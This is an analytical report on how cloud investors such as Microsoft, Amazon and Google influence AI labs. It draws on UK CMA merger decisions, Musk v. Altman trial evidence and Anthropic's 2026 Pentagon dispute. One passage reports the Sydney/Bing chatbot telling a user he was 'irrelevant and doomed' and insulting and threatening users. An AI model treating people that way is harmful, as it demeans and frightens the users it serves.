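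Some companies disliked the test even though Microsoft had been cleared under it. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* described it as so vague and broad that it cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer. If that is right, a finding of material influence does not by itself show that the influence is strong, while a finding of no material influence becomes more informative because the test is so easy to meet.

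| Partnership | Decision | Investor's position at the time | Finding on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Bonds convertible into under 1% of the shares; modest part of compute | No material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Notes convertible into non-voting shares; primary cloud provider | No conclusion |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Non-voting stake; supplier alongside Amazon | No material influence |
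| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Largest investor; exclusive compute supplier until January 2025 | High degree of material influence, but not control |

### Amazon and Anthropic

In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA ended its case without deciding whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, though it is often said to have cleared Amazon of this. To review the deal, the CMA needed to find more than influence. Either Anthropic's UK turnover had to be above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. Anthropic's UK turnover was too small, and the CMA could not find a product or service for which the companies' combined share was large enough.

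Amazon had consistently denied having material influence over Anthropic. The CMA recorded the denial without endorsing it and listed the parts of the deal it would have had to weigh. Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and could raise concerns about those issues. It also had at least one other right, which the CMA redacted. Anthropic used Amazon as its primary cloud provider, had committed to offer future models on Bedrock, and had licensed its models for use in Amazon's own services. The CMA wrote that each of these kinds of rights and agreements could, in some circumstances, contribute to a finding of material influence.

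None of the supply, distribution or licensing agreements was exclusive. That would have helped Amazon's case, as it helped Google's two months later. But Anthropic relied on Amazon more than on any other cloud company in 2024, so a conclusion would have been most useful for this partnership.

Anthropic would probably be large enough now for a similar inquiry to proceed. At its third-quarter 2026 sales rate, it would pass the old £70 million threshold for UK sales even if UK customers accounted for only 0.2% of its revenue.

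### Google and Anthropic

The CMA reviewed a large number of internal documents from Google and Anthropic and found no material influence by Google over Anthropic (*Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024).

Google had no votes and no right to a board seat. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust had worked at Google. But Google had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. It had obtained rights of this kind in a side letter, a separate private agreement first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon.

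The CMA accepted that consultation rights could help an investor influence a company, but thought Google's rights did not give it that influence over Anthropic, partly because other investors had the same or similar rights and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA also found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google in setting its commercial policy.

The regulator reasoned similarly about supply. Anthropic seemed to have arranged its contracts to avoid depending on one company. Amazon was its primary cloud provider, customers could buy its models from Amazon or directly from Anthropic, and it kept raising money from a range of investors. Staff at Google and Anthropic were often in contact, but mostly about technical matters such as running the models on Google's machines. The supply, distribution and funding agreements did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent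 for its decisions. The law firm Weil also stressed the lack of exclusivity in its account of the decision.

Officials who could demand internal documents looked for signs that Google was steering Anthropic's commercial policy and found none. This is the best evidence against the critics that any regulator has published. The officials might still have missed small concessions that managers made in anticipation of Google's wishes and never wrote down.

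One of the CMA's reasons is also less convincing for the speed of commercialisation than for competition. Amazon and Google each want Anthropic to use their own cloud, so each could resist the other's attempts to steer that choice. But both earn more when Anthropic sells more, so if each used its consultation rights to ask for an earlier release, their requests would reinforce each other. Both also have rival models, which gives them some reason to want a later release. The CMA did not examine which motive was stronger.

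### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA reached a different result in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). It found that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's commercial policy since its first investment in 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, but in September 2024 it described levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs and gave examples of their use. OpenAI was then trying to loosen its ties to Microsoft and may have hoped that a regulator's attention would help, but the CMA also found supporting evidence in Microsoft's own documents.

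Microsoft had few formal powers, and its vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. The FTC staff noted that one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. This was the investor Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI, although the signs that CCIA had called objective, such as board seats and vetoes, were mostly missing.

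Compute was one source of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly, and the CMA concluded that this gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI". The CMA redacted the details of what Microsoft had done, but stated that Microsoft's actions had affected OpenAI's ability to commercialise its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

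Critics of these deals usually fear pressure in the opposite direction. The CMA gives other, similar examples. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Later in 2024 OpenAI dropped another plan, which the CMA did not identify. The CMA redacted most of the reasons, so Microsoft may not have caused either plan to fail. Microsoft seems to have been content with a deal OpenAI discussed with Apple to put ChatGPT features into Apple's devices. In the published text, though, Microsoft used its influence over sales to protect its own products, and nothing shows it asking OpenAI to release a model sooner.

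The CMA was more likely to find the first kind of pressure than the second. Its officials worried that Microsoft might deny competitors access to OpenAI's models, and they searched for evidence of that. A message urging OpenAI to finish a model before a Microsoft conference would have been less relevant to their case, and they might have left it out.

Microsoft also had influence as OpenAI's largest funder, and the CMA saw instances in which it had used that position to affect OpenAI's commercial policy considerably. In October 2024 OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position in the planned restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA regarded Microsoft's right to consent to the restructuring as a type of investor protection, but thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. Microsoft consented a year later, in the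 deal that included OpenAI's $250 billion cloud commitment.

The CMA had opened its investigation because OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in these events. The board's reasons had nothing to do with Microsoft, which received less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Microsoft then hired Altman and offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to accept unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had little direct contact with the board. Altman passed on its views on the new directors, but those views were not decisive.

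The CMA thought that the board might not have reinstated Altman without Microsoft's active support. The job offer gave Microsoft leverage beyond its formal rights as a shareholder. Hundreds of employees had threatened to resign, and the threat was more serious because a company as rich as Microsoft had promised to hire them all. The board faced losing most of the people who could do OpenAI's work. However, the staff organised the petition themselves, so the episode also shows how much pressure a lab's own employees can apply.

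### Why the CMA stopped short of control

OpenAI had often acted against Microsoft's interests. It found new investors, sought compute elsewhere and made deals with other companies. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said was aimed directly at its own business customers. These examples helped Microsoft's case, but the product launches could be checked publicly. The launches also show OpenAI commercialising faster than its main investor might have liked.

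The decision comes closest to addressing safety in a statement by OpenAI that it alone decides which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. The CMA saw evidence that OpenAI developed its models independently, but published no finding on the safety budget.

The partnership changed while the CMA was investigating it. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, and in January 2025 it replaced most of its exclusivity over new compute with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy capacity elsewhere if Microsoft did not provide it. The CMA gave particular weight to changes like these, which made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft. *Open and shut?*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that the companies may have made some of the changes in response to the investigation. If so, the CMA judged a looser relationship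 than the one that had prompted its inquiry, and Microsoft's influence in 2023 was probably stronger than the decision implies.

Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which is enough for merger law to apply, but it had not moved up to control, so the CMA had no new merger to review. The CMA could not go back to the original investment either, because it generally has four months after a deal becomes public to refer it for an in-depth investigation, and that deadline had passed. In 2019 it had seen no reason to look, since OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK.

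The CMA wrote that its decision was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns, but many readers took it that way, as in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025). According to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*, some critics argued that government pressure on regulators to promote growth may have shaped the conclusion. The timetable did look odd. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) records a formal inquiry that opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day, after 15 months of preliminary work. Political pressure might explain why the CMA declined to go further, but not why it published findings so unwelcome to Microsoft.

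### What has changed since

*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reported in December 2026 that authorities on both sides of the Atlantic were investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI industry. The deals they would look at now are many times larger than those the FTC staff examined. The staff put Anthropic's promised spending at a minimum of $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's promise to Amazon alone had reached at least $110 billion by October 2026.

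Google's position has changed the most. When the CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, Anthropic's primary cloud provider was Amazon. Anthropic has since made a larger minimum commitment to Google than to Amazon, but it has also found more suppliers, which would count against a finding of influence under the CMA's test. The CMA might well reach the same conclusion about Google today, but it would need new evidence.

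## What court records show about Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA redacted most of what it learned about how Microsoft used its influence over OpenAI. A lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competing lab, has since made some of that history public. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, with Microsoft as one of the defendants. Lawyers showed the jury executives' emails and text messages, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified.

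### Why Microsoft won

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman breached it by building a for-profit company, and that Microsoft knowingly helped them. He asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion (Michigan Public, 2026), to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and to break up the for-profit company.

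In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk's claim against Microsoft to go to trial. Under the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Musk had to prove that Microsoft actually knew OpenAI's leaders were breaching a duty and gave them substantial help. Jurors could infer knowledge from the circumstances, but a hunch that something was wrong would not be enough.

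On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI and its founders too late, so they did not have to consider whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged wrongdoing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed with it, and the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, Fortune (2026) reported. Four days later, Musk was seeking permission to appeal and still had antitrust claims pending against OpenAI, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026).

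Microsoft's victory does not show how much influence it had over OpenAI, because an investor can push a lab to commercialise faster without knowing what its founders promised a donor. A defeat would not have settled the question either, since an investor can knowingly fund a breach of trust without speeding up commercialisation.

Microsoft's lawyers relied heavily on Musk's September 2020 post that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." They used it to show that Musk had known about his complaint for years before he sued in August 2024. They did not need to show that the post was wrong, and they ended their closing argument by asking the jurors to remember it.

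### What Microsoft and OpenAI told each other before ChatGPT

Some of the oldest messages suggest that OpenAI's managers already wanted to commercialise before Microsoft invested. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about a plan for a commercial venture in AI training hardware and services. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". His reaction suggests that he had not asked for the plan.

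In February 2022 Altman told Microsoft about another plan, to restructure OpenAI as it became "a more commercial effort". One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. Altman's motive is harder to interpret here because Microsoft had by then invested $3 billion and was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. He may have wanted the change for his own reasons, or he may have been offering Microsoft something he expected it to like.

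Notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives contain the phrase "we are effectively owning", and the judge inferred that the missing word was "OpenAI". Musk's lawyers treated the phrase as an admission of control. But the executives were discussing whether Microsoft might get caught up in Musk's complaints about OpenAI's secrecy, so the speaker may have meant that outsiders would hold Microsoft responsible.

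GeekWire reported on another document, a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to the company's board. The memo projected a $92 billion return on $13 billion invested. That figure equals the sum of the caps on Microsoft's returns from its three investments ($20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion), so it was the most Microsoft could earn at first, rather than the most likely result. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

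The $60 billion cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which gave Microsoft less reason to hurry OpenAI towards a profit. An investor that expects to reach its cap eventually loses little by waiting if the cap grows that fast. Microsoft's other income from the partnership, such as sales of products built on OpenAI's models, had no built-in annual increase. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft manager, said in recorded testimony that the company's total revenue from the relationship was about $9.5 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

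Microsoft also worried about depending on OpenAI. In April 2022 Nadella wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft had been a small software supplier to IBM in the early 1980s and later outgrew it. He testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to make do with less computing power. By then, cutting off OpenAI would have damaged Microsoft's AI plans.

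### The Bing test in India

The court heard that Microsoft apparently once gave users access to a model before the agreed safety review. The two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) explains that they had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product.

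Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk but objected to the precedent. She wanted the companies to have reliable safety procedures in place before the technology became more powerful.

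Microsoft has given several accounts of its Indian tests. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him he was "irrelevant and doomed". Journalists found the complaint in February 2023, after Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had insulted and threatened users. In response, Microsoft said that Sydney was an old codename for a feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020 (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's response did not make clear which model the user had encountered in 2022.

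In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It then said that a small test had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. This admission is better evidence than Campbell's testimony because it went against Microsoft's interest.

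Microsoft then launched the new Bing publicly in February 2023. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go more slowly, according to an agency story in the Lokmat Times. Microsoft went ahead anyway, and people were using GPT-4 through Bing about five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name in March. But Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared at the launch event, so he was at least willing to support it in public.

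This is the closest published example of a cloud investor releasing a lab's model sooner than the lab wanted. Microsoft did not need to threaten OpenAI, because it had a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products. According to the same Wall Street Journal report, a few Microsoft teams also had access to the models' code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). An investor with those rights can release a model itself, so a lab that wants more time has to persuade the investor to wait. Amazon and Google sell Claude to their customers, but it isn't publicly known whether either could launch an unreleased Claude model without Anthropic's agreement.

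Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that chief executive Sam Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. An article republished by Sarkari Forms says Tasha McCauley, a former director, described a similar falsehood about GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". That account probably merges two incidents, because OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023, a year after the Indian user's complaint. If so, Microsoft skipped one review and Altman tried to avoid another, with no sign that Microsoft had asked him to.

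### Five days in November 2023

TechCrunch reports that the Indian test was one of the concerns that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman. He had also not told directors in advance about the public launch of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year.

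The board announced Altman's dismissal on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Brockman resigned the same day. Nadella testified that someone on the board should have contacted him first because he headed OpenAI's largest investor, and he called the board's handling of the matter "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

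The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft almost immediately made a backup plan to take in OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff. Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors wanted Altman back, but on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch who had publicly favoured slowing AI development. A few hours later, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team.

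On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured the employees that there were jobs for all of them. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. That evening Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and that OpenAI's governance would have to change, but he did not say whether Microsoft wanted its own directors (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

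The board agreed late on Tuesday to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left, and two new ones joined.

### The texts about new directors

While negotiating his return, Altman discussed candidates for the new board with Nadella, Scott and Smith in a group text. The court first released the messages with the candidates' names blacked out. When Nadella testified in May 2026, Musk's lawyers introduced a fuller version, which GeekWire described.

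When Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, was proposed for OpenAI's board, Scott replied with a "strong, strong no". He suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board, but dropped the idea after Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and neither joined OpenAI's board.

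Microsoft's executives had less success getting the people they favoured onto OpenAI's board. Of the roughly dozen candidates they suggested or praised, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, later became a director. When Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, Smith called Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, too "mercurial" and too risky. Altman asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept the choice. Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Summers got the seat.

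This fits the CMA's finding that Microsoft's views on the new directors were not decisive. Nadella also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. But Altman asked Microsoft even though it had no right to be consulted. He was about to run OpenAI again and wanted to know whether its largest investor could tolerate a board before he accepted it. A manager who checks with an investor about directors may also do so about a product launch, though the stakes in November 2023 were far higher than in an ordinary week.

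One of Musk's lawyers asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he did not think safety had been the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from blowing up. His objections to Greene and Gordon concerned rivals, as did the CMA's published examples of Microsoft's influence. In the messages GeekWire describes, nobody at Microsoft asked for a board that would release models faster. Still, a board chosen for stability and business experience may be less likely to stop a launch than one that includes safety specialists.

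### Which levers Microsoft used

Microsoft had several ways to put pressure on OpenAI's board even though it held no seat. The evidence that it used them varies.

| Lever | What Microsoft had in November 2023 | Public evidence of use during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Exclusive supply of OpenAI's cloud computing | No known threat to reduce it |
| Model rights | A licence that would survive OpenAI's collapse | Nadella publicly stressed that Microsoft could carry on |
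| Unpaid funding | Much of the $10 billion promised in January 2023 | No known threat to withhold it |
| Jobs | The money and computers to employ OpenAI's staff | Offered to Altman and Brockman, then to all employees |

Microsoft had little to gain by threatening to cut off compute, because its own customers were using OpenAI's models. Nadella testified that he spent part of the crisis assuring them that the service would continue. A threat to withhold money would have been more credible. Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, much of which was due as cloud credits. The directors must have known that OpenAI needed the rest, so they may have worried about losing it whether or not anyone at Microsoft mentioned it.

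Discussing the model rights in a podcast interview, Nadella described Microsoft as "below them, above them and around them". Musk's lawyer presented this as a claim to control OpenAI. Nadella answered that he had meant the technology, and that Microsoft's position as a stakeholder in it would not disappear if OpenAI imploded. His explanation is plausible, but the position he described also gives Microsoft a bargaining advantage, because a company that can continue without its partner has less reason to compromise.

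The job offer was Microsoft's clearest use of leverage. Nadella said it was partly meant to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's lab. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified. The offer also changed what OpenAI's board could expect if it refused to reinstate Altman.

The bargaining formula used earlier shows how being able to hire a lab's staff strengthens a provider's position. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab and its provider earn 100 together, while the lab could earn 40 alone and the provider 20. The lab's share is then 40 plus half of the remaining 40, or 60. If the provider can hire almost all of the lab's staff, the lab alone might earn 5 and the provider alone 60. The lab's share then falls to 5 plus half of the remaining 35, or 22.5, without the provider interfering with the lab's computers or breaking a contract.

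The board had a duty to OpenAI's mission and was not bargaining over money. In principle, it could have let the company collapse if it thought the mission required that. But this would probably not have made anyone more careful, because Microsoft would then have employed most of the same researchers and kept its licence to their earlier work, with no nonprofit board overseeing them.

An investor could seldom use a job offer this way, because it requires much of the staff to be angry with the board at once, and usually a leader for them to follow. A dispute about three more weeks of testing would be unlikely to cause such a revolt, and some of the researchers the investor most wanted might side with the testers. The episode may still affect smaller decisions, since later directors know what happened to a board that lost the staff's support while a rich company was hiring.

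### Whether the employees would have won without Microsoft

OpenAI's employees had a large financial interest of their own in Altman's return. The company was arranging a tender offer, in which staff could sell some of their shares to outside investors at a valuation of about $86 billion. McCauley testified that the dismissal coincided with this offer. If OpenAI had collapsed, the sale would not have gone ahead and the shares might have become worthless. On this view, the staff defeated the board to protect their shares, and Microsoft merely offered them another place to work.

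The order of events partly supports this. Microsoft and the other investors wanted Altman back over the weekend, but the board appointed Shear anyway. It agreed to bring Altman back only after the employees' letter. In the letter, employees asked for his reinstatement and threatened to move to Microsoft only if the board refused. Employees with shares to sell would prefer reinstatement because it would save the tender offer, while a job at Microsoft might not make up for losing it.

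Staff would also have had other places to go. Nadella seems to have thought so, since he feared that Altman and Brockman would start a company or join a competitor. He testified that he worried about employees leaving en masse, which would have been bad for both OpenAI and Microsoft (The American Bazaar, 2026).

No other employer could have taken in 700 OpenAI staff as easily as Microsoft, which already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's models. A new company would have needed months to raise money and find chips, and its researchers could not have used those models. Microsoft's offer also made it much less risky for employees to sign with nearly all their colleagues than to resign alone, which could have lost them a job and valuable shares for nothing. *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), written at the end of the same week, says that nearly all of the staff had seemed as if they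 might quit and form a new team at Microsoft.

Some senior people gave reasons unrelated to shares. Murati had complained about Altman, but she backed his return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. When Altman texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026). Many employees may have signed for similar reasons, or because the board never properly explained itself. The public evidence is not enough to separate these motives, because the same people held shares, liked Altman and feared for their jobs.

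McCauley said the board reversed course because the staff had begun to side with Altman and because Microsoft was working to restore the status quo. The staff's threat was probably necessary, since Microsoft had failed to change the board's decision without it. Microsoft's offer made the threat much easier to carry out, and without the offer the board might have held out longer or made a better deal. The CMA similarly called Microsoft influential but not the driver of events.

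The result probably favoured faster commercialisation. OpenAI kept the chief executive who had launched ChatGPT without telling his board, and lost a replacement who wanted AI to slow down. But the employees' revolt would have produced most of that effect even if Microsoft had been an ordinary shareholder with no cloud business. Microsoft's position as a cloud investor gave it spare computing capacity, a licence to OpenAI's models and an urgent need to protect its own products.

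### What messages add to contracts, and what a trial leaves out

Microsoft's contracts gave it no say over OpenAI's directors in November 2023, but the texts prove that it had one in practice and show why it objected. The messages also contain evidence that the contracts could not have provided, some of which can count against a theory of investor pressure. Scott was uneasy about OpenAI's commercial plans in 2018, and Altman raised the idea of ending the nonprofit's control with Microsoft nearly three years before OpenAI publicly proposed a new structure.

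The court records need careful reading. People write carelessly in texts, and meeting notes may not match what anyone said. Altman and Microsoft were defendants, so Altman and Nadella had reason to explain their old messages favourably to the jury. Musk had a commercial interest in damaging OpenAI.

A trial makes public mainly the evidence that lawyers need to argue their case. Musk had to prove that Microsoft knew about a breach of trust, so his team looked for evidence that it did. Microsoft's lawyers argued that the company didn't know of any conditions on Musk's gifts and that he sued too late. They told The American Lawyer that they asked only what they needed to and otherwise tried to "stay out of the fray". Neither side had much reason to show the jury how OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on launch dates.

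The judge narrowed the evidence further. According to the Piedmont Exedra, she told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety of AI" when they discussed what Musk's expert, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, could say. She also disallowed most questions to Nadella and Taylor about the role of state attorneys general in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Jurors therefore heard little about the negotiation in which Microsoft's consent mattered most.

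Much of the material never became public. In January the judge granted a joint request from the parties, including Musk, to seal documents. She noted that much of the information was irrelevant to the motions before her and said she would reconsider if anyone used the documents at trial. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, dealt with further requests to seal documents and to exclude evidence. The names in the text thread became public because Musk's lawyers used it as an exhibit. A message about a model's release date that neither side used could still be under seal.

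Some of the most important exchanges were probably never written down. On the evening of 21 November, Nadella asked whether he could call Summers, and Altman sent him the number. If Nadella and Summers spoke that night, their conversation would not appear in the text thread.

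## Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon and the conduct of its investors

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use Claude, and the Trump administration threatened to cut the company off from every military contractor. Anthropic's cloud investors are military contractors, so they had a strong financial reason to want it to agree. This is the clearest test of whether they could get Anthropic to loosen a safety limit. Most of the dispute happened in public, whereas Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI in 2023 came out years later through a regulator and a trial.

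### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed. Anthropic let the military use Claude for purposes it did not allow other customers, including offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

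Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or switch it off. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that defence officials thought the two bans unnecessary because such uses were already illegal.

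On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

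In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that Anthropic refused because the phrase described exactly the kind of surveillance it feared most.

### What the designation threatened

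On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made each of them choose between that business and everything it did with Anthropic, including reselling Claude and renting out the machines that run it. A government order could therefore have forced a provider to switch off a lab's current capacity, which the provider could not credibly threaten to do in the earlier bargaining example.

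The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic's products from purchases for national security systems. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei as saying that the letter covered Claude only where customers used it as a direct part of their military contracts.

Anthropic's possible losses depended on which account of the dispute its customers believed. The Pentagon contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue (Mathews, 2026, *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*). But more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*). Its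 run-rate revenue was then about $19 billion.

Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, so a 10% fall would have cost the owner of a 15% stake $5.7 billion on paper. Amazon also needed Anthropic as a customer for its chips. But Amazon had just agreed to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's announcement and was taking Anthropic's place, so both companies' investments in it would have offset a little of their loss.

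### What investors did in private

In the days after the announcement, Amodei discussed the dispute with several large investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reported this on 4 March, citing people familiar with the talks. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, were also in touch with Anthropic's executives, and some investors contacted people they knew in the administration. Their main aim was to prevent a ban covering all Pentagon contractors.

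According to Reuters, the investors told Anthropic that they still supported it but wanted it to find a solution. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials, and one person called the trouble "an ego and diplomacy problem". These complaints were about how Amodei handled the dispute. Reuters did not report that any investor had asked him to give up either limit, although asking for a solution can imply such a concession.

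What Jassy and Amodei said to each other is not public. Jassy may have offered help or pressed for a compromise, or he may only have wanted to know what to tell Amazon's customers.

Jassy had also met Hegseth. Two people briefed on the meeting told Albergotti that Anthropic came up and that Jassy declined to take its side. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the administration, and another said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. The obvious explanation for Jassy's response is that he was protecting Amazon's business with the Pentagon, but if Anthropic had also asked Amazon to say nothing, he may have been doing what Anthropic wanted.

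Even on the less generous reading, Jassy's silence put no direct pressure on Anthropic to yield. But it suggested that Anthropic could not rely on one of its largest investors to take a risk on its behalf, and a lab without such support has more to lose when it refuses a government.

Other shareholders were divided. Mathews spoke to six Anthropic investors. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the two limits but thought that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not help.

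These investors have no cloud business, and Mathews noted that the largest shareholders would have more say than the roughly 270 others. The interviews show that an investor with nothing to sell to Anthropic or the Pentagon could also want the lab to take a softer line. They contain little about Amazon and nothing about Google, and the reporting by Reuters, Albergotti and Mathews does not cover Google's private contacts with Anthropic during the dispute.

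### What the cloud investors did in public

On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, wrote to Hegseth. It expressed concern about his use of a supply chain designation in a procurement dispute but did not name Anthropic. The letter let Amazon object through the trade group rather than in its own name.

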